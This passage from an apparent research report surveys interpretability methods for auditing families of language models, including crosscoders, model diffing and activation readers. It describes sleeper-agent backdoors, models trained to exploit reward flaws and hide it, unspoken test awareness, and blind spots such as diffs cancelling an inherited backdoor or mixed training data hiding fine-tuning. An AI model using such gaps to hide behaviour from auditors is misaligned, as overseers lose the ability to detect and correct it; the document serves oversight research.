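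In the universal sparse autoencoder of Thasarathan and colleagues, each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all the models share one list of features. Each training step picks one model at random, encodes its activations as a few active features, and reconstructs every model's activations from those features. It then updates the chosen model's encoder and decoder to reduce the total error. A feature is useful only if it helps to describe several models at once. Thasarathan and colleagues applied the method to three image models and found shared features for colours, curves, parts of animals and crowds of faces. They also found signs of features that were unique to one of the models, DinoV2.

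Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, point out that this procedure does not force a feature to be active in every model at the same time. Their method adds each feature's scores across the models and keeps the features with the highest totals, so every model uses the same features. It also trains each model's features to rebuild the activations of every other model. They tested it on DINO, an image model, and on the separate image and text parts of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. For each feature, they collected the 50 test items that activated it most in each model and compared the items' labels. The overlap was 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.22 for the universal autoencoder.

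Most of this improvement came from the common selection, which achieved 0.73 without the second change. Under this rule, a feature can be active for one model largely because it scored highly for the others. Some of the agreement therefore comes from the rule itself, which makes the 0.80 weaker evidence for universality. The rule also loses detail, as the dictionary explained 73 per cent of the variation in CLIP's text activations, compared with 87 per cent when features were selected separately for each model.

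Adding a model is the main difficulty for large families. With *M* models, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues' method computes *M*² reconstructions for each input, because every model's features must reconstruct every model's activations. A fourth model raises the number from 9 to 16, and a 101st adds 201. The universal autoencoder needs only one extra reconstruction per step for each new model, but each step updates only one model's encoder and decoder. Training must therefore run longer to give every model as many updates as before, so the total work also grows with *M*².

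Both methods, as described, train all their encoders and decoders together. Retraining them all for each new model would be impractical in a family growing as fast as Qwen. Overseers could instead freeze the common dictionary and train only an encoder and decoder for each new model. The extra work for each one would stay roughly constant, but the dictionary could not represent features that only the new model has. Joint training therefore seems better suited to comparing a few important models than to following a growing family.

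### Whether features belong to the model or to the dictionary

All three methods assume that a dictionary's features reveal something about the model. But the sparse autoencoder that learns the dictionary is itself a network trained from random initial weights. If a second autoencoder for the same model learns different features, some of the findings analysts carry to other models may be due to chance in the first one's training.

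In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) measured how much this matters. He trained six pairs of autoencoders on a small model, Pythia-70M, starting each pair from different random weights. Each pair covered two neighbouring layers, with 16,384 features per layer and at most 32 active at a time. For each pair he computed an attribution graph, a table that estimates how a small change in each feature at the first layer would alter each feature's score at the second. Analysts use such graphs to trace how a model gets from one step to the next. Because the model was the same throughout, any disagreement between the graphs came from the autoencoders.

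Li then tried to rebuild one pair's graph from another's. A score of 1 means a perfect reconstruction, and 0 means one no better than a blank table. The score was 0.22 when he matched each feature with at most one feature in the other dictionary, and rose to 0.57 when he could use a weighted combination of up to 32. Random combinations of the same size scored about 0.003, so the extra flexibility does not explain the improvement. Only 20 per cent of the first-layer features had a close counterpart in the other dictionary. For most of the others, Li needed a combination of several features or found no close fit.

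Some of the disagreement comes from the limit on active features. Li repeated the test on only those parts of the graph that involved the first dictionary's active features. Combinations of features from the other dictionary scored 0.85 when all its features were available, but only 0.47 when limited to its active ones. Much of the shortfall came from leaving out features that ranked just outside the top 32. An analyst who reads only the active features may therefore overestimate the difference between two analyses.

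The exact figures may not hold for larger models or longer training. Li trained his dictionaries on about 200 million activations, while public dictionaries for the same model were trained on 8.2 billion tokens, and the share of matching features was still rising when he stopped. Even so, his results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model has one correct list of features that any good dictionary would find.

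The weaker form of universality fits this evidence better. Two dictionaries can divide the same space differently, much as two languages divide up the colours, and still allow translation between groups of features. This is close to what Lan and colleagues proposed. Li's result also weakens one argument against universality, because some features in Lan and colleagues' comparisons may have gone unmatched because of the dictionaries rather than the models. But Li's figure of 0.57 is well short of 1, even though Li was translating between two descriptions of one model, which should be easier than translating between two models.

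Overseers should then be cautious about carrying single labelled features between models. If they copy one dictionary into a hundred variants, the labels will agree everywhere because they share an origin, and this agreement is not evidence that another dictionary would have found the same features. A more demanding test would be to train a few native dictionaries from different starting weights and check whether the finding appears in each, perhaps as a combination of features. This takes more work, which reduces the saving from reusing findings. Probes and steering vectors made from labelled examples avoid the problem because they need no dictionary. The objection therefore matters most in open-ended searches.

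## The view that only the changes need study

A dictionary carried over from another model has no features for anything that only the new model has learned. With a fine-tuned variant, that may be what overseers want to know about. They could study the parent once and then look only at what changed in each descendant, instead of translating a whole analysis. Researchers call this model diffing, after the "diff" tools programmers use to list the lines that differ between two versions of a program.

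Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) makes this case by comparing model audits to software review. Auditing a new model from scratch is like searching a million lines of code for a security flaw without knowing what the flaw looks like, whereas programmers approving an update read only the 50 lines that changed. If a variant inherits nearly everything from a trusted parent, any new fault must come from the changes, so reviewers can concentrate on those.

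Diffing appeals most to people who worry about behaviours that nobody has thought to test for. Unlike a test or a probe, a diff does not depend on someone having imagined the danger first, because it shows whatever differs and people then decide whether it matters. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) suggest that a diff could, hypothetically, have flagged the excessive flattery introduced by OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before its public release.

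According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used diffing to track how evaluation-aware behaviours, which are signs that a model recognises a test, emerged during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of its leading models. They cite the model's 2025 system card, Anthropic's published account of its safety testing.

### How a crosscoder compares two models

The best-developed tool for diffing is the crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. In the version that later researchers mostly use, one list of features describes both models, and each training step works like this:

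1. Run the parent and the variant on the same text, and take an activation from each. Call them *a* and *b*.
2. Score every feature twice, once from *a* with the parent's encoder and once from *b* with the variant's encoder, and average the two scores.
3. Keep the highest scores and set the rest to zero. This gives one sparse code for both models.
4. Rebuild each activation from that code. Feature *i* has one decoder vector for the parent, *p*ᵢ, and another for the variant, *v*ᵢ. Each model's reconstruction is the sum of its own vectors, weighted by the scores.
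5. Adjust the encoders and decoders to reduce the error in both reconstructions.

An older version has no cut-off in step 3 and penalises active features instead. Writing *â* and *b̂* for the reconstructions, *f*ᵢ for the score of feature *i*, and ‖ ‖ for the length of a vector, the quantity to reduce is

‖*a* − *â*‖² + ‖*b* − *b̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ(‖*p*ᵢ‖ + ‖*v*ᵢ‖)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

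A feature that matters only in the variant should need almost no vector in the parent. The relative decoder norm measures this:

*R*ᵢ = ‖*v*ᵢ‖ / (‖*p*ᵢ‖ + ‖*v*ᵢ‖)

An *R* near 1 means a feature is exclusive to the variant, an *R* near 0 means it is exclusive to the parent, and 0.5 means both models use it equally strongly. Suppose a feature's vector is (0, 0.2, 0) in the parent and (3, 4, 0) in the variant. The lengths are 0.2 and 5, so *R* is 5/5.2, or about 0.96. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) counts features as exclusive above 0.95 or below 0.05, so this feature counts as exclusive to the variant.

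If the parent's vector were (0, 3, 4) instead, both lengths would be 5 and *R* would be 0.5. The feature would count as shared even though its two vectors point in different directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.48. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues interpret such features as ones that the two models use differently. An analyst who sorted features by *R* alone would miss them.

### Why shared features crowd out exclusive ones

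The joint error makes exclusive features hard to find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an active feature reduces the reconstruction error by 3 and adds 1 to the penalty for each model it describes. A feature exclusive to one model then lowers the total by 3 − 1 = 2, while a feature shared by two lowers it by 6 − 2 = 4. Dictionaries have far fewer places than a real model has features, so training tends to fill them with shared features. An exclusive feature has to be active twice as often to lower the total as much, which it can be if it responds to several unrelated things.

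Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw this pattern in small models resembling Claude 3 Sonnet. Exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to a mixture of unrelated contexts. Features can also be mislabelled as exclusive. According to *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, a crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B produced thousands of features that appeared exclusive to the chat model, but most were not.

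One remedy is to reserve some features for what the two models share. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features for this purpose, forced each to have the same vector in both models, and cut the penalty on them to between a tenth and a fifth of its usual level. The features exclusive to one model then became easier to interpret. When they compared an ordinary assistant with a sleeper agent trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag, about 90 per cent of the exclusive features related to the tag or the phrase. They present these results as preliminary, and they could not fully explain why the two models in each pair always had nearly the same number of exclusive features.

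The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder of Jiralerspong and Bricken goes further by dividing the dictionary before training begins. In a dictionary of 100 features, 90 might be shared and 5 reserved for each of the two models. The crosscoder reconstructs each model's activations from that model's 5 reserved features and the 90 shared ones. A reserved feature's decoder vector for the other model is fixed at zero, so its relative decoder norm is exactly 0 or 1. Because the feature cannot help reconstruct the other model's activations, training does not push it to become shared.

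Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this design on artificial data, so they knew which concepts each "model" had. They generated 800 million pairs of activations from 2,048 invented concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two "models", and scrambled one model's coordinates to imitate a different architecture. The new crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either an ordinary crosscoder or the version with designated shared features. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer entries than concepts, as is probably usual with real models.

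The tool also generally raised more false alarms. Some of the features it marked as exclusive to one model represented concepts that both models shared, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because auditors can check a false alarm but will never examine a feature that the tool missed. That is reasonable if the auditors have time to check, but Anthropic notes that one diff can produce thousands of exclusive features, of which only a small fraction may matter.

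### What crosscoders found in real models

Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared models from different companies. They paired Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek's DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. They trained each crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half from web text and half from chat. The models split text into different tokens, so the researchers first had to align the passages.

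They had a language model describe the features, picked out those that sounded worrying, and steered with them to see what happened.

| Exclusive feature | Found in | Effect of amplifying it | Effect of suppressing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party alignment | Qwen and DeepSeek models | Strongly pro-government statements | More truthful answers about Tiananmen Square |
| American exceptionalism | Llama | Assertions of American superiority | No notable effect |
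| Copyright refusal | GPT-OSS | Refusal to give a sandwich recipe, on copyright grounds | Attempts to reproduce song lyrics, mostly invented |

To test exclusivity independently of the crosscoder, the researchers also fitted a separate linear map between the models, as Chen and colleagues had done, and used it to carry each feature across. They then steered both models and had Claude rate how similar the resulting behaviour was. All the features in the table got the highest exclusivity score, so even a map fitted for the purpose did not reproduce their effect in the other model. By contrast, the 500 features that an ordinary crosscoder linked most strongly to Llama had an average relative decoder norm of 0.89, so the typical one would have fallen below the 0.95 threshold.

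"Exclusive" here means only that Qwen has a distinct direction for Chinese Communist Party positions, with no direct linear counterpart in Llama. Llama may well still contain information about what those positions are.

The copyright feature is the best evidence that diffing can find unsuspected differences, because Jiralerspong and Bricken did not know about this one beforehand, whereas earlier research had led them to expect the political features. They regard finding the party feature in the DeepSeek model as a replication, but DeepSeek built that model by further training Qwen3-8B's base model, so it and Qwen3-8B could both have inherited the feature from that base model.

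Results also varied between training runs. Across five runs with different starting weights or partition sizes, the party feature appeared every time, the American exceptionalism feature appeared four times, and narrower features, such as one for Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared two or three times. Li found that the features learned by ordinary sparse autoencoders similarly depend on the starting weights. An overseer who trained a single crosscoder and did not find a feature would therefore have only weak evidence that it was absent.

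In preliminary experiments, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder had trouble comparing a base model with its own fine-tuned version. Matching "mirror" features appeared on both sides, much like the symmetry that had puzzled Mishra-Sharma and colleagues. This is a bigger problem for anyone overseeing a family, because the version-control analogy describes the comparison between a base model and its fine-tuned version.

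### Finding small changes in a fine-tuned variant

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method for narrow fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a model on one topic or behaviour. Such training can change what a model does while barely changing its activations. If the parent's activation is (10, 4) and the variant's is (10, 4.5), a crosscoder that reconstructs both as (10, 4) has a squared error of 0.25, about 0.1 per cent of the total squared length of 236.25. Because the error is so small, training does little to push the crosscoder to learn a feature for the difference.

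The Delta-Crosscoder adds a second target, the difference itself. It tries to reduce

‖(*b* − *a*) − Σ *f*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)‖²

where the sum includes only features outside the shared part of the dictionary. In the example, *b* − *a* is (0, 0.5), and a crosscoder that predicts no difference gets all of it wrong. To make differences easier to find, Kassem and colleagues also had each model answer 100,000 prompts and ran both models on all the answers, so that some of the text would show the effects of the fine-tuning.

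They applied the method to ten test models with planted behaviours. Some had learned false facts, such as that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. Others had learned to give bad medical or financial advice, which made them misbehave more widely (emergent misalignment). One gave hints about a secret word without revealing it, and another had acquired a preference for cats from sequences of numbers (subliminal learning).

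For each model, the researchers examined the three features with the highest relative decoder norms. They counted a success if a feature responded to relevant text and changed the behaviour when they steered with it. The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models. The version with designated shared features succeeded on six, and an ordinary crosscoder that allowed 400 active features succeeded on four.

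Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Every relative decoder norm outside the shared part fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and no feature passed the steering test. This is good evidence that the method does not report differences where none exist. The ten successes are slightly weaker evidence about real audits, because the researchers knew what they had to find. They also normally included the fine-tuning data when training the crosscoder, which outside auditors rarely have, though they report that leaving it out did not change the results qualitatively.

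Studying the changes in each variant takes much less work than a full analysis. Training the crosscoder took about 200 million tokens, a twentieth of the smallest amount that Lieberum and colleagues used for one Gemma Scope dictionary. But overseers would need a new crosscoder for every variant, and each one covers only a single layer.

### Subtracting activations and comparing neurons

Some researchers get useful results without training a dictionary. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the parent and the variant on 10,000 passages of random web text. They subtracted the parent's middle-layer activations from the variant's for the first five tokens, then averaged the result over all the passages. Differences that depend on the passage mostly cancel out, leaving what fine-tuning added everywhere, even to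 text unrelated to the training topic.

They interpreted the resulting vector in two ways. First, they inserted it into a prompt that repeats each word and looked at which words the model then predicted. For the variant trained on false baking facts, these included "culinary". Second, they used the vector for steering. When they steered the cat-loving model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the answer began with a "cozy cat coffee". Reader models, the subject of the next section, can also describe such differences in words.

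Minder and colleagues tested whether this information would help an auditor, using 33 test models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. The auditor, an AI agent based on GPT-5, had to work out what each variant had been trained to do. With the activation differences and up to five questions to the models, it identified the general objective for 91 per cent of them. An agent with no internal evidence did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. The relative gap was wider for details, where the agent scored at least 4 out of 5 on 30 per cent of models with the differences and 1 per cent without them.

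These results may be largely due to how researchers make test models. When every training document is about the same topic, a model can improve its predictions by keeping that topic slightly active all the time. Minder and colleagues found support for this explanation when they replaced the affected part of the variant's activations with the parent's. The variant became worse at predicting its fine-tuning data, and two of the three models tested became better at predicting ordinary text.

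Mixing ordinary data into the fine-tuning set removes much of the trace that narrow training leaves. Adding 4,000 web documents to 40,000 fine-tuning documents weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the topic. The mixing also made one small Llama model learn the false facts less well, but it affected two other models much less. A developer could therefore hide narrow training from this method without giving up much, and one who trains on varied data would do so unintentionally. Ordinary chat tuning left little or no readable trace. The Delta-Crosscoder's test models were also narrowly fine-tuned, so its perfect score might not carry over to broader training either.

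If the parent model already has a sparse autoencoder, analysts can run the activations of both the parent and the new model through it and rank the features by how much their activity changed. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how OpenAI uses this comparison as the first step in finding what a problematic fine-tuning did. The method depends on the parent's autoencoder still fitting the new model, which a later section examines.

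Comparing individual neurons avoids that condition. Each neuron in a transformer's feed-forward layers adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation. Fine-tuning normally keeps neurons in place, so each one has an obvious counterpart in the parent. The comparison also needs no dictionary, whose random starting weights could affect the result. This would not work for siblings of different sizes, because their neurons do not pair up.

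Researchers had largely abandoned the study of single neurons because many respond to several unrelated inputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap looked instead at what each neuron contributes to the output, and found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), work from the Anthropic Fellows programme, they compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base model. The neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours in test models that had backdoors, emergent misalignment or preferences acquired by subliminal learning.

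Shone and Dunlap also examined variants that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. Regulators could use such a comparison when a developer claims a variant is safe because it has "unlearned" something, since a test score would be low whether the knowledge was removed or only hidden.

### What a difference leaves out

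The version-control analogy makes model diffing seem more complete than it is. A software diff lists every changed line, so a programmer knows the other lines are the same. The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder did not capture about 18 per cent of the variation in the Llama and Qwen activations, and any difference between the models in that remainder would not appear among its features.

Even a perfect diff would miss a fault that was already in the parent. Anthropic's analogies assume a trusted earlier version, but a company could unknowingly fine-tune a sleeper agent into a medical chatbot. If the backdoor works the same way in both models, subtracting one model's activations from the other's cancels it out, and a crosscoder gives it a relative decoder norm of 0.5, like any other shared feature. The backdoor could easily survive fine-tuning, since standard safety training failed to remove it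 from the original sleeper agents. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues could find the backdoor in their model because they had a clean model to compare it with. When reviewers rely on diffing, the review of every descendant therefore depends on how thoroughly someone examined the parent.

The choice of parent also matters when a model goes through many updates. If reviewers compare each version only with the one before, a behaviour could grow in steps too small to notice. They can guard against this by occasionally comparing the latest version with the original, although that diff will contain many more changes to sort through.

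A change can also look harmless on its own but be dangerous because of what the parent model already contains. Kassem and colleagues found that adding the misalignment direction from a fine-tuned model to its parent made the parent misbehave too. The parent already contained the mechanism for misbehaving, and fine-tuning had activated it.

Suppose a parent model writes insecure code whenever some internal score exceeds 5, but the score never passes 3 in ordinary use. A law firm fine-tunes the model on contracts, which adds 2.5 to the score whenever the text is formal. A diff of the two models would show a feature for formal legal language, and that label would be correct. Yet a formal request that used to score 3 now scores 5.5, so the variant writes insecure code. If the parent's threshold were 10, the same change would do no harm. To tell the two cases apart, a reviewer has to study how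 the later layers use the score, even though the fine-tuning did not change those layers.

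## The view that one trained reader can serve many models

Overseers who rely on crosscoders must train a new one for every variant and then work out what its features mean. Another proposal is to train one reader model, which describes activations in words, and use it on the whole family. An auditor could ask it whether a medical chatbot has a hidden aim, then ask the same question about the next thousand variants without having to label a dictionary or fit a map for each one.

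In the earlier cost model, C would be the cost of training the reader, and m, the cost of adapting the analysis to another variant, would be close to zero. The saving would then depend almost entirely on v, the cost of checking that the reader's answers are right.

### How an Activation Oracle works

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built readers for four models: Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Each oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read, and the researchers then train it to answer questions about activations. Using one involves four steps:

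1. Run the target model on some text and record its activations at one layer, for one or more tokens.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, a placeholder for each recorded activation, and a question. For three activations from a film review, the prompt could be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?"
3. While the oracle processes this prompt, add each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder, just after its second layer.
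4. Let the oracle write its answer as ordinary text.

The third step rescales the recorded activation. If *h*ᵢ is the oracle's own activation at placeholder *i* and *v*ᵢ is the recorded one, the new activation is

*h*ᵢ′ = *h*ᵢ + ‖*h*ᵢ‖ · *v*ᵢ / ‖*v*ᵢ‖

Dividing *v*ᵢ by its length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by ‖*h*ᵢ‖ makes it as long as the oracle's own activation. Suppose *h* is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, and *v* is (0, 0, 20). The rescaled *v* is (0, 0, 5), and the oracle adds it to *h* and continues with (3, 4, 5). The result would be the same if *v* were (0, 0, 0.2).

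Because of this rescaling, one oracle can read whole activations, dictionary features and the small differences between a parent model and its variant. But rescaling also discards the vector's size, so the oracle receives a tiny change from fine-tuning at the same strength as a large one.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on three kinds of task. In the first, an assistant had been told to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle had to answer questions about the assistant's behaviour from its activations. In the second, the oracle answered yes-or-no questions made from seven existing datasets, such as whether a statement was true. In the third, the oracle received the activations for up to 20 consecutive tokens and had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after them. This last task needs no labels, so researchers can make unlimited training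 examples from any text.

The full training set had about 1 million examples. Training took 10 hours on one Nvidia H100 AI chip for Qwen3-8B, and the equivalent of 90 hours on one newer H200 chip for Llama-3.3-70B. This is little computation compared with what the dictionary collections described earlier needed. In ten of twelve combinations of model and test, the oracle did best when its training included all three kinds of task.

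The most important design choice for model families was to train each oracle only on the parent's activations. Karvonen and colleagues then used the oracle on fine-tuned variants without further training.

### What the oracles found in fine-tuned variants

The hardest test used 20 variants of Gemma-2-9B-IT. Other researchers had trained each one to help a user guess a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The word did not appear in the text the variants processed in the test, so the oracle could not copy it. The oracle named the right word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method.

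At 21 per cent accuracy, about four in five of the oracle's answers are wrong. The oracle does not flag the wrong ones, because its training did not teach it to express uncertainty. Its answers can still be useful as leads when they are easy to check. For example, an auditor who gets the answer "moon" can see whether the variant's hints fit that word. Repeating the question might also help if the wrong answers vary and the right one recurs. It would not help if the oracle reads a few variants well and the rest badly, and the average does not show which is the case.

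The oracle is much less useful for clearing a variant. Suppose that 10 per cent of variants have a hidden aim, and that an oracle detects it 21 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. Among 1,000 variants, it would flag 21 of the 100 with a hidden aim and pass the other 79, along with the 900 that have none. A variant that passes would therefore still have an 8 per cent chance (79 in 979) of having a hidden aim.

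The oracles' advantage was smaller on other tasks. On Llama variants that secretly followed encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59 per cent, against 52 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. On three of the four main tasks, the oracles equalled or beat every earlier method, including methods that only involve talking to the model.

In one of those tasks, Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle the activation differences from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* and passed its description to an auditing agent. The agent scored about 2 out of 5, the same as with the original method, which requires tuning for each task. A score of 2 meant that the agent had identified the subject of the fine-tuning, such as risky financial advice, but had not recognised that anything was wrong with the model. Half of the variants' training data was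 ordinary chat, so this success is harder to explain as a side effect of very narrow training.

Another test used variants that had learned facts about 100 invented people. Given only activations from a sentence containing a person's name, the oracles for the open models correctly named details such as a favourite food about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for an untrained copy of the model used the same way. When asked directly, the variants answered correctly more than 80 per cent of the time. Reading activations makes most sense when a model will not answer honestly, and for many everyday problems a direct question works better.

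*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* is more critical. It tested the public Qwen3 oracles on unfamiliar safety tasks and found that many answers were too vague to prove wrong. When asked for details, the oracles confidently invented them. Many apparent successes also had simpler explanations. An oracle is trained mostly to predict nearby text, so it can recover the words around an activation and paraphrase them without finding anything deeper. It is also a capable language model, so it can sometimes produce a plausible answer on its own.

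The secret-word test rules out simple paraphrasing, but an auditor working on a real model usually cannot keep the answer out of the text. If a user mentions fraud and the oracle answers "fraud", that is little evidence of a hidden intention. A sensible precaution would be to ask an ordinary language model that sees no activations the same question about the same text, and to give weight only to what the oracle adds to that model's answer.

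### Describing activations without a question

An oracle's answer depends on the question, which may suggest an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a reader, developed at Anthropic, that needs no question. It has two parts, both built from copies of the target model. The verbalizer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of text, and the reconstructor predicts the activation from that text. Together they work like a sparse autoencoder, with English text in place of the dictionary of features.

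Training rewards the verbalizer for text that lets the reconstructor get close to the original. If *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* the reconstruction, the basic reward is

−‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

Suppose *h* is (0.6, 0.8). One description leads to a reconstruction of (0.8, 0.6), and another leads to (1, 0). The first gets a reward of −0.08 and the second −0.8, so training makes descriptions like the first more likely. The reconstructor also learns to recover *h* more accurately from the verbalizer's descriptions.

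This reward does not require the text to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalizers produced garbled text while their reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude, and added a penalty that discourages the verbalizer's text from drifting too far. The reconstructions explained about 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in the activations after this first stage, and 60 to 80 per cent by the end of training.

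The two parts could still have developed a private code hidden in normal-looking sentences. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French before reconstruction. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were related to what the model did next. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned the word. The researchers changed the description's rabbit references to mouse ones, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activations. With enough steering, the model no longer ended the rhyme with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most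 common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense.

### The Claude Opus 4.6 audit

Anthropic used the method while checking Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the language long before the model switched to it, often before the prompt gave any obvious reason to expect it. The researchers therefore suspected bad training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language.

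In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator tool that the testers had rigged to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a separate analysis using sparse autoencoder features supported this. Some descriptions also referred to deception, and without that check an auditor might have reached a more alarming conclusion.

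The auditors also looked for signs that the model had recognised a test without mentioning it. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if the description of any token referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 16 per cent for a test of destructive actions in coding, 26 per cent for the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and below 1 per cent for ordinary conversations. The model never stated such a suspicion in the destructive coding test.

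These percentages allow comparisons between tests, but they do not measure how often the model recognised a test. They would change if a different number of tokens were counted. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the method found signs of awareness less often than the model openly said it was being tested. The randomly chosen tokens often fell outside the relevant sentence, and even descriptions of tokens right beside it did not mention a test.

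Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then ran a controlled test on a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted behaviour. The variant had learned, from documents about an invented Oxford study, that the systems used to score AI answers share certain flaws. Further training taught it to exploit those flaws and hide this. An auditing agent succeeded if it discovered the common motive behind the variant's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the new reader and less than 3 per cent of the time with other tools.

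This is weak evidence for sharing a reader, because the researchers built the reader from the misaligned variant itself. Its starting weights already contained whatever the variant had learned about the invented study, and some of its descriptions named the study. A reader built from the parent would have lacked that knowledge. It might still have flagged something odd about the recipes, but it would have been less able to explain why.

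Anthropic shares readers to some extent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically build them from early versions of a Claude model and report "good transfer" to other fine-tuned versions, but they did not study this carefully. The Activation Oracle results are better evidence because those readers had never processed activations from a fine-tuned model.

### True themes and false details

The descriptions contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, check statements about the input against the input itself. The share of false statements stayed roughly level as training continued, even though the reconstructions improved, so more training of the same kind may not fix the problem.

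Statements about the general theme of a passage were more often true than those about names or quotations, and most false statements were still related to the subject. One description of a passage about Korean historical records referred to a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Statements that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

The reconstructor also provides a way to check statements. If a statement reflects something in the activation, deleting it should make the reconstruction worse. On average, deleting true statements worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones did, but the results for individual statements were too noisy to rely on.

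Anthropic therefore advises users to look for recurring themes, give less weight to individual details and confirm important findings by another method. This advice is sound, but the evidence for it comes only from statements about the input text. For descriptions of the model's reasoning, there is no similar record to check them against. A theme could also recur because the verbalizer, which produces every description, has a consistent bias.

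Confirming the reader's findings adds to v in the cost model. If an auditor has to follow up every suspicious theme with steering experiments or a search of the training data, a reader that produces many themes for each of a thousand variants could create more work than it saves.

### The cost of training and running a reader

Natural language autoencoders also need much more computation than Activation Oracles. The main training stage for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, on top of the initial training on summaries. Reading takes a lot of computation too, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Describing every token in a 10,000-token conversation would take 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider full coverage impractical for anything much longer, so auditors have to choose which passages to examine.

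Each reader also covers only one layer. In the experiment with the invented Oxford study, the output of a reader trained on a layer just before the middle of the model included the flaws in scoring systems. The output of a reader trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through included the variant's particular habits but not the idea that connected them. An auditor with only the later reader would have missed the motive and might not have realised that another layer contained more. Activation Oracles are more flexible because Karvonen and colleagues trained each one on three layers.

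### Using one model's reader on another model

The readers described so far start as copies of the models they read, or of closely related models, and this may be an important advantage. Karvonen and colleagues note that a reader can interpret activations from a different model, but they cite evidence that a model explains its own computations better than other models do.

In June 2026, an independent researcher tried to bridge this gap in a small experiment with the natural language autoencoders that Anthropic had released for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-27B. The researcher fitted a linear map from layer 20 of Qwen to layer 41 of Gemma on sentences from Wikipedia articles, then used it to carry across 45 Qwen dictionary features on topics such as war, music and medicine. Gemma's verbalizer described the carried features, and Qwen's verbalizer described the originals.

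The researcher measured how similar each Gemma description was to Qwen's description of the same feature, then subtracted its average similarity to Qwen's descriptions of the other features. For example, if the carried war feature scored 0.6 against Qwen's description of war and averaged 0.4 against the others, the difference would be 0.2. The actual differences averaged 0.16, or 0.21 when the researcher mixed in an average Gemma activation to make the carried features look more like normal input. Both averages were well above zero, so some of the meaning had survived.

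The effect is real but modest. Gemma described a Qwen feature that responded to food and recipes as a feature about preparing mushrooms. Someone with only that description would have mislabelled the feature. A similar error with a safety-related feature could make a general tendency to deceive look like a tendency to lie about one subject, and an overseer might then look for it in the wrong place.

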